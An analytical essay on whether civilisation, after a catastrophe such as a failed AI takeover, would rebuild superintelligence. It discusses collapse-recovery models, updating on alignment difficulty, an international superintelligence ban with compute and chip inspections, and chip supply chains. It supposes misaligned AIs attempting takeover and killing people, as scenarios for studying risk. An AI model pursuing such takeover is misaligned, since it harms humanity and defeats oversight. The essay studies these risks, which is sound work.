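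It is hard to know how much weight this argument deserves, because no other civilisation has reached this point and nobody can say what a typical one would do. Someone who thought today's AI companies and governments were unusually reckless could use the same reasoning to expect a safer rerun. One reader thought survivors would benefit from starting afresh, since they could see which institutions had failed and would be free of the incentives that now keep bad ones in place. Another expected them to realise early on that an older civilisation had built something like human-level AI, which would transform the politics of building it again. The same reader warned that this knowledge could also speed up progress, which already seems frighteningly fast. Investors would know from the start which technologies had paid off, so they might put money into AI sooner.

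A rerun could also avoid catastrophe and still lead to a worse future. MacAskill suspects that the effect on how good the future is matters at least as much as the added risk of catastrophe, although he is unsure whether a rerun would make the future better or worse. He thinks today's world is unusually liberal and democratic for its level of technology, so a rerun would probably produce a less free one. He also expects a world of rival powers to collapse more easily than one under a single authoritarian government, so he thinks setbacks would tend to destroy freer societies. When challenged, he conceded that the case was not very strong. A reader added that each run gives a small group another opportunity to seize permanent control. If a group had already done so in the first run, however, a collapse might give people a chance to escape.

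### Models in which each collapse makes the next attempt harder

Before MacAskill's draft appeared, a forum author writing as Arepo modelled civilisations that collapse and recover many times. Arepo used Markov chains, models in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states are extinction, a struggle for survival just after a disaster, preindustrial life, industrial life, the time of perils, settlement of more than one planet, and settlement of other star systems. A civilisation that enters the first or last state stays there. Arepo treats a civilisation that reaches other stars as safe because hardly any single disaster could then destroy it.

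The simplest version is the cyclical model, in which civilisation's chances of moving up or down from a given state stay the same however many times it has collapsed. MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks simplifies this further by folding all the stages of recovery into one step that always succeeds. In Arepo's version, survivors can die out before they recover. Arepo did not design it around AI, but later commented that replacing the state of living on several planets with one of having human-level AI would capture MacAskill's concern fairly well.

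The decay model adds a count of previous collapses, k, and lets the probabilities change with it. Arepo expects the chances of success to fall as k rises, mainly because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. But the first few attempts after a collapse could have a better chance than ours if survivors were much more careful with dangerous technology.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Arepo. Suppose the first run carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, q is always 50%, and p doubles with every rerun until it reaches 100%. The eventual risk is then 31%, compared with 18% if p stays at 10% and 13% if p halves with every rerun. The trend matters much less when setbacks are rare. If q is 10%, doubling p with every rerun raises the eventual risk only from 11% to 12%, because few civilisations reach the more dangerous runs.

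The speed of the decline would also affect what people today should protect. If it is steep and mostly due to scarce resources, humanity has a limited number of attempts, however long each one takes. Leaving resources for later civilisations could then be more useful than helping survivors recover quickly. A nuclear war would also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy materials those civilisations could have used. If the decline is slow and each attempt is unlikely to succeed, small but lasting damage becomes important. Pollution that lowered the chance of success by a few tenths of a percentage point per attempt could matter a great deal over hundreds of attempts, even though it would hardly affect any single one.

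The third model focuses on the time of perils and divides it into years of technological progress, so a lesser shock can set civilisation back a few years without causing a collapse. Arepo's example is an economic depression that sets progress back ten years. If the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, ten more years of exposure raise the chance of a collapse by about 2 percentage points. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4%. Arepo offers these figures only to show the rough scale. On these figures, even small setbacks could matter if they were common or easy to prevent, which supports Owen's objection to the 100-year threshold.

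Arepo acknowledges that the models represent AI only crudely, leave out changes in people's values, and ignore history apart from the number of collapses. They treat a civilisation that re-industrialised after 500 years the same as one that did so after 10,000, although only the later one might find regrown forests and an atmosphere free of its predecessor's carbon dioxide.

### What surviving once would show

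The models so far treat p as a matter of chance. A reader who signed as Simon objected that much of the risk may come from ignorance instead. Suppose you have a fair coin and a trick coin, and you don't know whether the trick coin has two heads or two tails. You would give either coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing tails on the next toss, but the trick coin has none.

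Simon suggested that alignment might be like the trick coin. It may always work given enough data, or it may never work, and people do not yet know which. If they align one superintelligence, they will have learned that it works, and they could expect to align the next one too. The possibility of misalignment would then add nothing to the risk of building another, however frightening it had been the first time.

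Ord called this a key point, but added that many cases lie in between. People may be unsure which of several risk levels is correct. As an illustration not taken from Simon or Ord, suppose you are 80% confident that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each run, and 20% confident that it is hard, with a 46% risk. Your overall risk estimate for the first run is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%.

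The chance of being in the easy case and surviving is 0.8 × 0.99 = 79.2%, and the chance of being in the hard case and surviving is 0.2 × 0.54 = 10.8%. Together these give a 90% chance of survival, so survivors have an 88% chance of being in the easy case and a 12% chance of being in the hard case. Their risk in the next run is therefore 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 46%, or 6.4%. With a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk falls from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.6. Surviving a second run would lower the risk of a third to about 4.1%.

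There is a general rule behind these numbers. If m is your average estimate of the risk and v is the variance of the risk levels you consider possible, the risk after one survival is

m − v/(1 − m).

In the example, v is 0.0324, so the risk falls by 3.6 percentage points. If the danger is pure chance, v is zero and survival is no evidence about future risk. If alignment either always works or always fails, v takes its largest possible value, m(1 − m), and the risk falls to zero.

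The same correction applies to Arepo's models and to MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks. Arepo noticed that if humanity somehow reached its hundredth civilisation without dying out or settling other stars, people would have strong evidence that both outcomes were unlikely in any one attempt. Arepo eventually decided that the models should use today's best estimates and not try to anticipate such discoveries. But using one average estimate for every run overstates the eventual danger when people are unsure of the true risk. In the example above, with a 50% chance of a setback after each run, the formula gives an eventual risk of 18% if p is 10% for every run. Calculating the easy and hard cases separately and averaging the results gives 14%.

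MacAskill accepted that the rerun risk from alignment should be lower than his draft implied. But he argued that if alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail whatever people do, working on it today is also less valuable than it seems. The objection therefore reduces the importance of preventing a first failure as well as a second. Another reader replied that a world in which alignment is easy is still worth thinking about, because other disasters would then be the main threat to a good future. MacAskill also noted that the danger from engineered pandemics seems to depend more on chance than on facts we don't yet know, so surviving one period of exposure is weaker evidence that people would survive the next. His reply helps with deciding what to work on, but it does not justify returning to the draft's higher estimate of rerun risk.

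How much survivors could learn from a first success depends on how similar the second attempt was. They might build a different kind of AI, with less computing power and fewer experts, under governments that behaved quite differently. If there were an even chance that the difficulty of the second attempt was unrelated to that of the first, the 6.4% risk in the example would rise to 8.2%, halfway back to the original 10%. Worse conditions could push the risk above 10%. Suppose the survivors had lost the methods that made the easy case safe, so that its risk rose from 1% to 10%, while the hard case stayed at 46%. The second attempt would then have a risk of about 14%, even though people had good evidence that alignment was easy.

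Peter Salib, another reader, argued that losing the methods might not be so serious, because survivors could rediscover them. Some of today's alignment techniques, such as training a system by rewarding it for good results, closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable. If that remained true for superintelligence, anyone able to build one would probably have found much of what they needed to align it. Salib acknowledged that nobody yet knows whether such techniques will work on a superintelligence.

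Simon's argument also assumes that people survived because they had aligned their AI. After a failed takeover, they would have survived despite a misaligned one, which would be evidence that alignment is hard. They would have learned that people can defeat an AI of that strength, but the next one might be stronger.

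## The view that survivors would refuse to build another

People who had defeated a hostile AI might decide never to build another. Warnings about superintelligence today rest mostly on argument, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject a premise. Survivors could cite the deaths it caused as evidence, so they might agree on a lasting ban that people had never accepted on argument alone. Civilisation could then continue for thousands of years without trying again, even if it had the means.

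Cappelen and colleagues call such a future a cultural plateau, in which people ban the research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. They see three obstacles to a ban today. There is no global agreement that AI threatens human survival. Governments and companies expect great rewards from more capable systems. Even if they all thought the risk too high, each would hesitate to stop while its rivals continued, because a successful developer keeps much of the reward but shares the risk with everyone.

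A catastrophe would weaken all three. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer in 2024 that states can force industries to comply in an emergency, but that AI had so far produced only a line on a graph. Survivors would have lived through an emergency, and would weigh any promised rewards against losses they had seen. An accident might also help rivals coordinate by making one option obvious to all of them, such as a ban on the specific capability that caused the damage. Cappelen and colleagues find it tempting to think that if an AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban AI permanently.

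They add two conditions. People must be able to see that an AI caused the disaster, and it must not seem that a small change to the system would have prevented it. A failed takeover would meet the first condition but might not meet the second, since some engineers would say they knew which safeguard had been missing. If other AIs had helped people win, the survivors would also have seen AI save them. People who had lost an aligned superintelligence in a war would have no AI disaster to react to, and those whose AI had simply stopped working might blame their dependence on it rather than the technology itself. The argument for refusal is therefore strongest after a failed takeover and much weaker after most other ways of surviving.

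The view also applies to people born long after a collapse. Matt Putz, commenting on MacAskill's draft, expected a rebuilt society to learn early about its predecessor's AI. Such a society could ban the technology before it had any AI companies to lobby against the ban. Today's governments may find a ban harder every year because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, people resist giving up a technology once it is part of their work and private lives. But the rebuilt society would be banning something none of its members had ever seen, relying on the accounts of people who had died centuries earlier.

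### What a ban would have to control

Cappelen and colleagues describe bans of increasing severity. The mildest would allow existing systems and forbid more powerful ones, but the line between them would be blurred. A stricter ban would cover all machine learning, and the most extreme would cover all artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages. The most extreme ban would be by far the easiest to define, but a society that accepted it would lose most of modern medicine, finance and engineering.

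The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published a detailed plan for a milder ban in November 2025. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would control chips, training and research.

The limits on training are based on total computation. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, slightly less than some of the leading models of 2025 needed, or more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

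To make these limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. A group would count as large if it had more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

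Chip limits alone would eventually fail, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, examines how such checks might work, but leaves open exactly which research to forbid. It suggests that the ban might have to include work that would undermine inspection, such as methods for training one model on machines in many places.

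The plan assumes a world with working governments, satellites and airports. Inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and each country would have to update its register of these chips at least every 90 days. After a disaster, some of these controls would be much easier to maintain than others. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement.

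| What the ban controls | What inspectors need | Prospects in a badly damaged world |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Access to a few factories and their suppliers | Good, since few or no factories would be running |
| Existing chips | Sales records, intelligence agencies, data on power use | Poor, since records may be lost and owners can hide chips |
| Large training runs | Staff in data centres who can read the code | Fair at known sites, poor elsewhere |
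| Research | Interviews, informers, contact across borders | Poor, though few experts may be left to watch |

A collapse would weaken the means of enforcing a ban, but it would also reduce the need for one, because there would be no factories to inspect if nobody could make chips. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, and estimated that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence. A war or a failed takeover might already have done much of this dismantling, and others would have years to notice a country that was rebuilding.

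The danger would return during recovery. Survivors would have to restore an international inspectorate before anyone restored advanced chip production, although food, power and medicine would seem far more urgent. They might also have to do this without the United States and China, the two countries the MIRI plan depends on. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. In a damaged world, the leading countries would be different and the gaps between them probably longer, but others could still catch up if a ban covered only the leaders.

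The plan is also meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring can take over. Survivors who copied this plan would only be postponing the second superintelligence until they thought it safe. Their descendants might be much better prepared to build it, but they would still have to decide when they knew enough, and could be wrong.

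### Why later generations might break the ban

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposed a technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that even if a society neglected one line of research for a long time, general progress in instruments and understanding would eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort would succeed. Under a ban on advanced AI, for example, engineers would still want faster computers for weather forecasting and drug design, and neuroscientists would still study how brains learn. Each advance might enable a smaller group to build superintelligence, until police enforcing the ban had to find a few people with ordinary equipment.

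The conjecture gives no timescale, and Bostrom acknowledged that it could be false. It would fail if people continued to do science but never developed some technology that they could have developed. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be such a case, so citing the conjecture against the ban partly assumes that the ban would fail. The conjecture is still useful for showing that either the authorities would have to keep extending the ban to new fields, or science as a whole would have to slow down.

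Any country that broke the ban could also gain a great deal. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that anger over rapid automation might lead to a ban. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that unrest in Europe would do little to change policy in the United States or China, and that countries without a ban would pull ahead in economic growth. As an illustration, if AI raised a country's growth from 2% to 5% a year while its neighbours stayed at 2%, its economy would double relative to theirs in about 24 years. The neighbours would then have to give up their own ban, accept a weaker position or use force.

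Survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would still have rivals, and a ban on superintelligence could collapse even if nobody broke it. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might fear a secret project enough to consider leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. With damaged satellites and few inspectors, governments would find it harder to disprove rumours of such a project.

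Each new generation would also have to decide whether to keep a ban that it had not chosen. If a generation lasts 30 years and each one keeps the ban with probability r, the ban lasts 3,000 years, or 100 generations, with probability r¹⁰⁰. This is about 37% if r is 99%, and 0.6% if r is 95%. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, r would have to be about 99.9%. A ban is harder to maintain when many countries could break it. If ten countries could build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 1% chance of trying in any generation, the chance that none tried would be about 90% over one generation and 37% over ten.

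These numbers are too pessimistic if some bans are much more durable than others and nobody knows in advance which kind they have. Suppose r is equally likely to be 99.9% or 90%. Using the average, about 95%, gives a ban a 0.6% chance of lasting 3,000 years. But the durable kind lasts that long about 90% of the time and the fragile kind almost never does, so the true chance is about 45%. Whether a ban could be permanent therefore depends mainly on whether people could make one that almost every generation would keep.

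### Whether a ban could last without advanced AI

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay published in August 2025, MacAskill argues that some events in the coming century could permanently affect how good the future is, even if humanity survives. He rejects the common assumption that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over a very long time as later events overwhelm them. If he is right, the survivors of a catastrophe might also make lasting choices, including a decision to forbid AI.

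But most of his mechanisms depend on very advanced technology. AI could run institutions that never change their goals, rulers could live far longer, people could design the values of their successors, and the first settlers of other star systems could keep what they had claimed. A society that banned advanced AI would lose the first of these and would probably find the others much harder to achieve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's case for lock-in over millions of years also relies on artificial general intelligence. So a society that forbids such AI also seems to give up the tool that could make the ban permanent.

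The authorities could use weaker AI to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which could help search shipping records or spot suspicious patterns of power use. This might make the ban last much longer. But an AI that could interpret the founders' wishes in circumstances they had never imagined, and defeat every challenger, would have most of the abilities the ban was meant to prevent. If people made an exception for it, they would have built the guardian described in the first view, and would run the same risk of getting its values wrong.

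A ban could last for centuries without machinery that could last for millions of years. Religious food laws have survived for more than two thousand years without AI, through exile and the fall of several empires, because parents taught them to their children and communities valued them as part of who they were. Cappelen and colleagues hope for a similar taboo against AI research, as strong as those against human cloning and eugenics. After a catastrophe, people might hold to such a taboo as firmly as they would to a religion.

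Food laws can survive many violations, however, because other families can carry on when one stops observing them. By contrast, a single successful project to build a superintelligence could end the ban for everyone. Long-lived customs show that a large community can keep a prohibition for a very long time, but not that a whole world can keep one without exception. The argument that a ban rules out the best means of enforcing it is therefore strong against a perfect ban lasting a million years, but much weaker against one lasting five hundred, particularly if AI remains so difficult to build that only a large organisation could do it.

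### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known example of a society that turned away from a powerful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own in large numbers. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, gunners under the warlord Oda Nobunaga helped destroy the Takeda clan's army.

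Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, described what followed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the Tokugawa government brought gunmaking under central control from 1607 and then ordered so few weapons that the craft shrank. Many in Japan's large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a barely trained farmer kill a swordsman. The sword also had great symbolic value. Because the islands were hard to invade, the rulers did not need guns to keep foreigners out. Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and took the story as evidence that people can choose to abandon a technology and still progress in other fields.

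Historians of the period have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), described a countryside in which guns remained common, largely because farmers used them against boar and other animals that ate their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. After the government crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. That peace explains much of the fall in demand for guns, even if the Japanese had no wish to give them up. On this reading, Japan kept its firearms but regulated them and had little reason to improve them.

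The example is still useful because a government did restrict a dangerous technology for a very long time. But the shoguns had advantages that a government banning AI might lack. Gun control strengthened them against their own subjects, so each new ruler had a selfish reason to continue it, whereas an AI ban would require rulers to give up a source of power. The shoguns could also tolerate thousands of guns in villages, as long as nobody raised an army with them.

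The restrictions lasted while Japan could keep foreign powers at a distance. From the 1630s the shogunate tightly limited foreign trade and travel, and improvements in European weapons had little effect on Japan. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1853 an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the next year. The shogunate and its domestic opponents both bought modern guns, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

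A worldwide ban would face no outside threat like Perry's fleet. But a collapse could divide the world into regions that recovered at different speeds and knew little about one another. If one region kept the ban while another rebuilt its industry without one, the first could be threatened as Japan was, and its rulers might conclude they had to build a superintelligence of their own.

### How a ban could lead slowly to a rerun

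A ban that lasted might also lead to civilisational decline. MacAskill's draft on Sisyphus risk describes a "Butlerian backlash", a name from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people rise up against thinking machines and forbid them. In the draft's scenario, humanity survives the arrival of human-level AI, but with serious scares, and a religious or ideological movement then wins a complete ban on advanced AI. Birth rates stay low. Over the following centuries the population shrinks, important industries close, universities and similar institutions wither, and people lose the ability to maintain complex systems.

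MacAskill imagines that by 2400 a few hundred million people might live in societies with little technology and no means of making advanced chips. The effect on the distant future would be much the same as that of a war or a released plague, though neither would have happened. Eventually the population would grow again and rebuild its industry, and people would have to face the development of AI a second time.

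Sustained low birth rates could produce a fall this large. To go from 8 billion people to 300 million in 375 years, the population would have to shrink by about 0.9% a year on average. With 30 years to a generation, each generation would be about 77% as large as the one before. In a country with low child mortality, that means about 1.6 children per woman, which is more than many rich countries have now.

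The ban would make such a decline more harmful, because robots and AI could otherwise keep factories running as the number of workers fell. A society that had forbidden advanced AI would have to rely on human workers, and a chip industry needs many specialists and a large market to pay for them.

One reader of the draft doubted that the population would keep falling, because groups with many children would gradually replace those with few. A group of one million people that grew by 2% a year would number about 1.7 billion after 375 years, several times the population of the entire world in MacAskill's scenario. This is a serious objection to the claim that the population would decline for centuries without interruption, although the group would have to maintain its high birth rate and keep its young people from leaving. It is a weaker objection to the claim that industry would be lost, since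 some of today's fastest-growing communities, such as the Amish, avoid much modern technology. The decline could therefore be shorter than MacAskill supposes and still last long enough for the chip factories to close.

He does not say why the ban would have lapsed by the time growth resumed. Perhaps the institutions that enforced it would have decayed with the rest of society, or people would have forgotten the reasons for it. Another reader suggested that if the relevant knowledge survived, and the first society had not simply been lucky, the next one might repeat what had worked. It could come close to building advanced AI, remember why its ancestors had stopped at that point, and ban it again. It could then go through the same decline unless it also found a way to sustain its population and industry without AI.

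## Whether the chips, factories and energy would remain

If survivors could not make or power the computers, it would matter little whether they wanted to build another superintelligence or had banned it. Survivors might have lost only a few data centres, or they might be living by hunting and gathering. Researchers have mostly studied the worst cases, asking how long people who had lost all industry would take to regain it.

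### Regaining industry

Luisa Rodriguez made detailed estimates in a draft written in 2019 and 2020. She published it more than two years later, partly because other researchers were already building on it, and warned that some of it was probably wrong. She starts from a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both farming and industry, so their descendants have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

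Farming began separately in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that people needed little more than a stable, mild climate to start, and she expects survivors to farm again within years if the climate still suits crops. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some economic historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Song China had blast furnaces, printing with type and water-powered textile machines, but growth stalled when the dynasty fell. Others think Britain owed its success to a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. One case is too few to settle this, and by the eighteenth century trade spread ideas so quickly that a second independent start was unlikely anyway.

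Rodriguez treats the start of industry as a random event that is equally likely in every year after farming begins. The chance that industry has not started after t years is then e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average wait. If Britain industrialised about when expected, she puts μ at 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. If Britain was lucky, and industry had only a one-in-ten chance of starting so soon, μ is about 90,000 years.

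She then divides these averages by a factor for what survivors would inherit. Leftover machines and depleted resources could multiply the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5. Books could multiply it by 1.1 to 2, a healthier and faster-growing population by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and habits, such as the scientific method, by 5 to 10. A dislike of technology might slow it slightly, multiplying it by 0.9 to 1. Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The average wait falls to between 100 and 3,700 years in the hopeful case and between 1,000 and 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

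The factor for institutions and habits is the largest, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the combined factor would be about 0.5 to 9, and the hopeful range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her short recovery times therefore depend mainly on whether people would keep modern ways of thinking and organising through a collapse.

To estimate the odds of recovery, Rodriguez compares the waiting times with the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. The long survival of the genus *Homo* implies a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. A much more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, lowers the chance to 32% in the pessimistic case. Neither calculation allows for anything that keeps people poor without killing them, and she has since become less optimistic for this reason. Extreme global warming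 could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

MacAskill puts the chance of regaining today's technology at well over 95%. This is close to her estimate but not independent support for it, because he advised the larger project that included her research. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, is more cautious. In a comment on a video by A Happier World, a channel that popularises MacAskill's book, he wrote that a collapse without recovery was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's.

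Jehn (2024) reviewed research on early populations and found that most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster, and modern civilisation has had few. Early populations also had much less to rebuild, because regaining the same number of farmers does not require the thousands of specialised suppliers that chipmaking does.

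A Happier World gives the more recent example of Hiroshima, where some trains were running within days of the atomic bombing and the population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima could get help from undamaged parts of Japan and trade with other countries. Rome lost the empire that had supported it and did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would be more like the Romans, because no intact country could send them engineers or spare parts.

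Even a successful industrial recovery might leave people far from being able to build AI. About two centuries passed between Britain's first factories and the first microprocessor. Books and ruins could shorten that period, but a society with railways and electric light would still have much to relearn before it could make a useful chip.

### Industry without easy oil

Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors could rebuild civilisation, supervised Rodriguez's draft. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people had already extracted the easily accessible oil, but that plenty of coal remained near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Metal would be less of a problem. Someone rebuilding a thousand years later could dig up a skyscraper's frame and smelt it, because even badly rusted steel is a rich ore.

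In an essay quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell considered whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels and concluded "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The main problem is heat, because smelting metal, melting glass and making cement or artificial fertiliser all take high temperatures, which people now get mostly from coal, gas and oil. Survivors could burn wood for heat and use wind or water for electricity, but the forests could support only a fairly small population. They would also have to know how to build efficient turbines and engines.

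Rodriguez thinks survivors would have enough coal. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, roughly twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. It is a surface mine, so they wouldn't need to dig deep shafts or pump water out of them. They could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and comes from trees that grow back.

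Her comparison shows that the coal exists, but not that survivors could mine it that fast. The mine's workers use enormous electric shovels and diesel trucks to remove tens of metres of earth and rock, whereas British miners in 1850 had mostly picks and steam pumps. Miners also tend to take the easiest seams first. Worldwide, companies could profitably extract about a trillion tonnes of coal with today's methods, and people burn nearly nine billion tonnes a year. At that rate these reserves would last a little over a century, although higher prices would make more coal worth mining.

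How much coal survivors found would therefore depend on when the collapse came. A Happier World argues for closing coal power stations quickly, partly to leave coal for people who might need it to rebuild. Rapid growth under a superintelligence could use up the accessible coal in a few decades, or it could replace coal with solar power and leave most of the coal in the ground. Rodriguez expects today's resources to support one recovery or perhaps a few, but doubts they would support many. This fits Arepo's assumption that each collapse makes the next attempt harder.

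This dispute is about rebuilding an entire economy, but a small group that wanted to run some computers would need far less energy. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 5.7 kilowatts. Solar panels lose only about half a per cent of their output each year, so many would still work after fifty years, though the electronics that connect them would need replacing much sooner. A fuel shortage could delay a second superintelligence for centuries if the survivors had lost industry altogether, but it would hardly affect those who still had dams, reactors and solar farms.

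### A simulation of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated 1,000 years of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures. Each civilisation begins with a stock of resources, R₀, and uses a fixed amount each year, the depletion rate δ. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After r_d dormant years, it restarts with a fraction, r_f, of the original stock. This recovery fraction includes what people have saved or can reuse and what nature has replaced.

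If no random disaster strikes, the first collapse comes after

R₀/δ years,

and each later collapse comes

r_d + r_f R₀/δ years

after the one before. In a future called Ouroboros, R₀ is 800, δ is 1.3 and r_d is 70 years, so the first collapse comes after about 615 years. With a recovery fraction of 0.15 or less, civilisation collapses three times in the 1,000 years. It collapses twice if the fraction is between 0.2 and 0.5, and once if it is 0.6. Combining a low recovery fraction with a high depletion rate produces up to eight collapses. If δ is below 0.8, the resources outlast the simulation and there is no collapse.

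Another future, Living with the Land, has a depletion rate of 2.5 and a recovery fraction of only 0.1. Civilisation lasts 240 years at first, then alternates between a century of dormancy and about 24 years of activity. A society like that would probably never have enough time to build a chip industry.

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in all 200 simulations. In six of those, the depletion rate and the recovery fraction affected the results most. In the other, the frequency of random disasters mattered more. Blanco and colleagues conclude that using resources more slowly may do at least as much to prevent collapse as guarding against disasters.

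This conclusion partly follows from the model's assumptions. Resources never regrow while civilisation is active, so any society that uses them will eventually run out, and a higher recovery fraction only delays the next collapse. A real economy, however, might switch from coal to sunlight. The longest dormant period in the ten futures is 100 years, which is at the short end of both the range Jehn reports for early societies and Rodriguez's estimates. Blanco and colleagues say they assumed their recovery values rather than observing them.

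The model is also a poor guide to whether a civilisation could build AI. It counts a society as active whenever it has any resources left, even if it has lost most of its technology. In the model, technology does not affect how fast people use resources or how soon they recover, so the share of technology that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results. The model is most useful for showing how a society could go through several recoveries that were each too short or too poor to bring back its most complex industries.

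### What an advanced chip factory depends on

The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore and made the plastic, and Long Now reports that the finished toaster worked for thirty seconds. Chips depend on many more trades than toasters do, and some of the most important steps have only one or two suppliers in the world.

The finest circuits require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In each machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a glowing plasma. Mirrors from another German firm, Zeiss, then focus the light onto a silicon wafer. The machine has more than 100,000 parts, and the factories that use it rely on ASML's engineers to keep it running.

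Chipmakers also need extremely pure materials. Wafer producers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and much of the quartz pure enough for this comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina where Hurricane Helene stopped production in 2024. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers. Even basic chemicals could be hard to get after a collapse. Factories clean wafers with very pure sulphuric acid, and Rodriguez notes that people have already extracted most of the sulphur from easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but they would need good chemists.

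The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading processors, including Nvidia's H100, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Processing a wafer takes about three months and more than a thousand steps, and even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers in progress. In 2018, a power cut of about half an hour at a South Korean factory cost Samsung more than $40 million. After a winter storm shut Samsung's factory in Texas in February 2021, normal production took more than a month to resume, even though the building and staff had survived.

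A disaster could stop production by destroying only part of the industry. If production depended on five irreplaceable suppliers, each with an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that all five survived would be about 3%. In practice, their chances of survival would be linked, since a war or a plague would probably affect several at once, but losing any one of them would still stop production.

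Survivors could manage with older chip designs. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, on Nvidia V100 chips, which TSMC made without extreme ultraviolet light. The Chinese company SMIC has also produced fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines. But nearly all of those older machines come from ASML and its Japanese competitor Nikon, and the machines also need pure materials and steady power. Using older chips would remove some of the hardest manufacturing steps, but hundreds of others would remain.

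Working machines would help survivors rebuild chipmaking less than they would help with simpler industries. Rodriguez mentions that engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the metal screw thread, but survivors could use a good screw from an old workshop to cut new ones. They could not use a lithography machine to make another. To copy one, they would need lasers, vacuum pumps, mirrors and control chips of similar quality, and they would have to rebuild the industries that make them.

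The MIRI researchers estimated that an otherwise undamaged world would need a decade or more to rebuild a dismantled chip industry. Survivors who still had an industrial economy and many of the engineers might take several decades. Those who first had to regain steam power would need much longer.

### How long existing chips would last

Salvaged chips could allow a second attempt long before anyone could make new ones. If a graphics processor lasts five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, survivors would have little time. However, that estimate is for chips in use, and companies often retire working chips because newer ones are faster or use less power.

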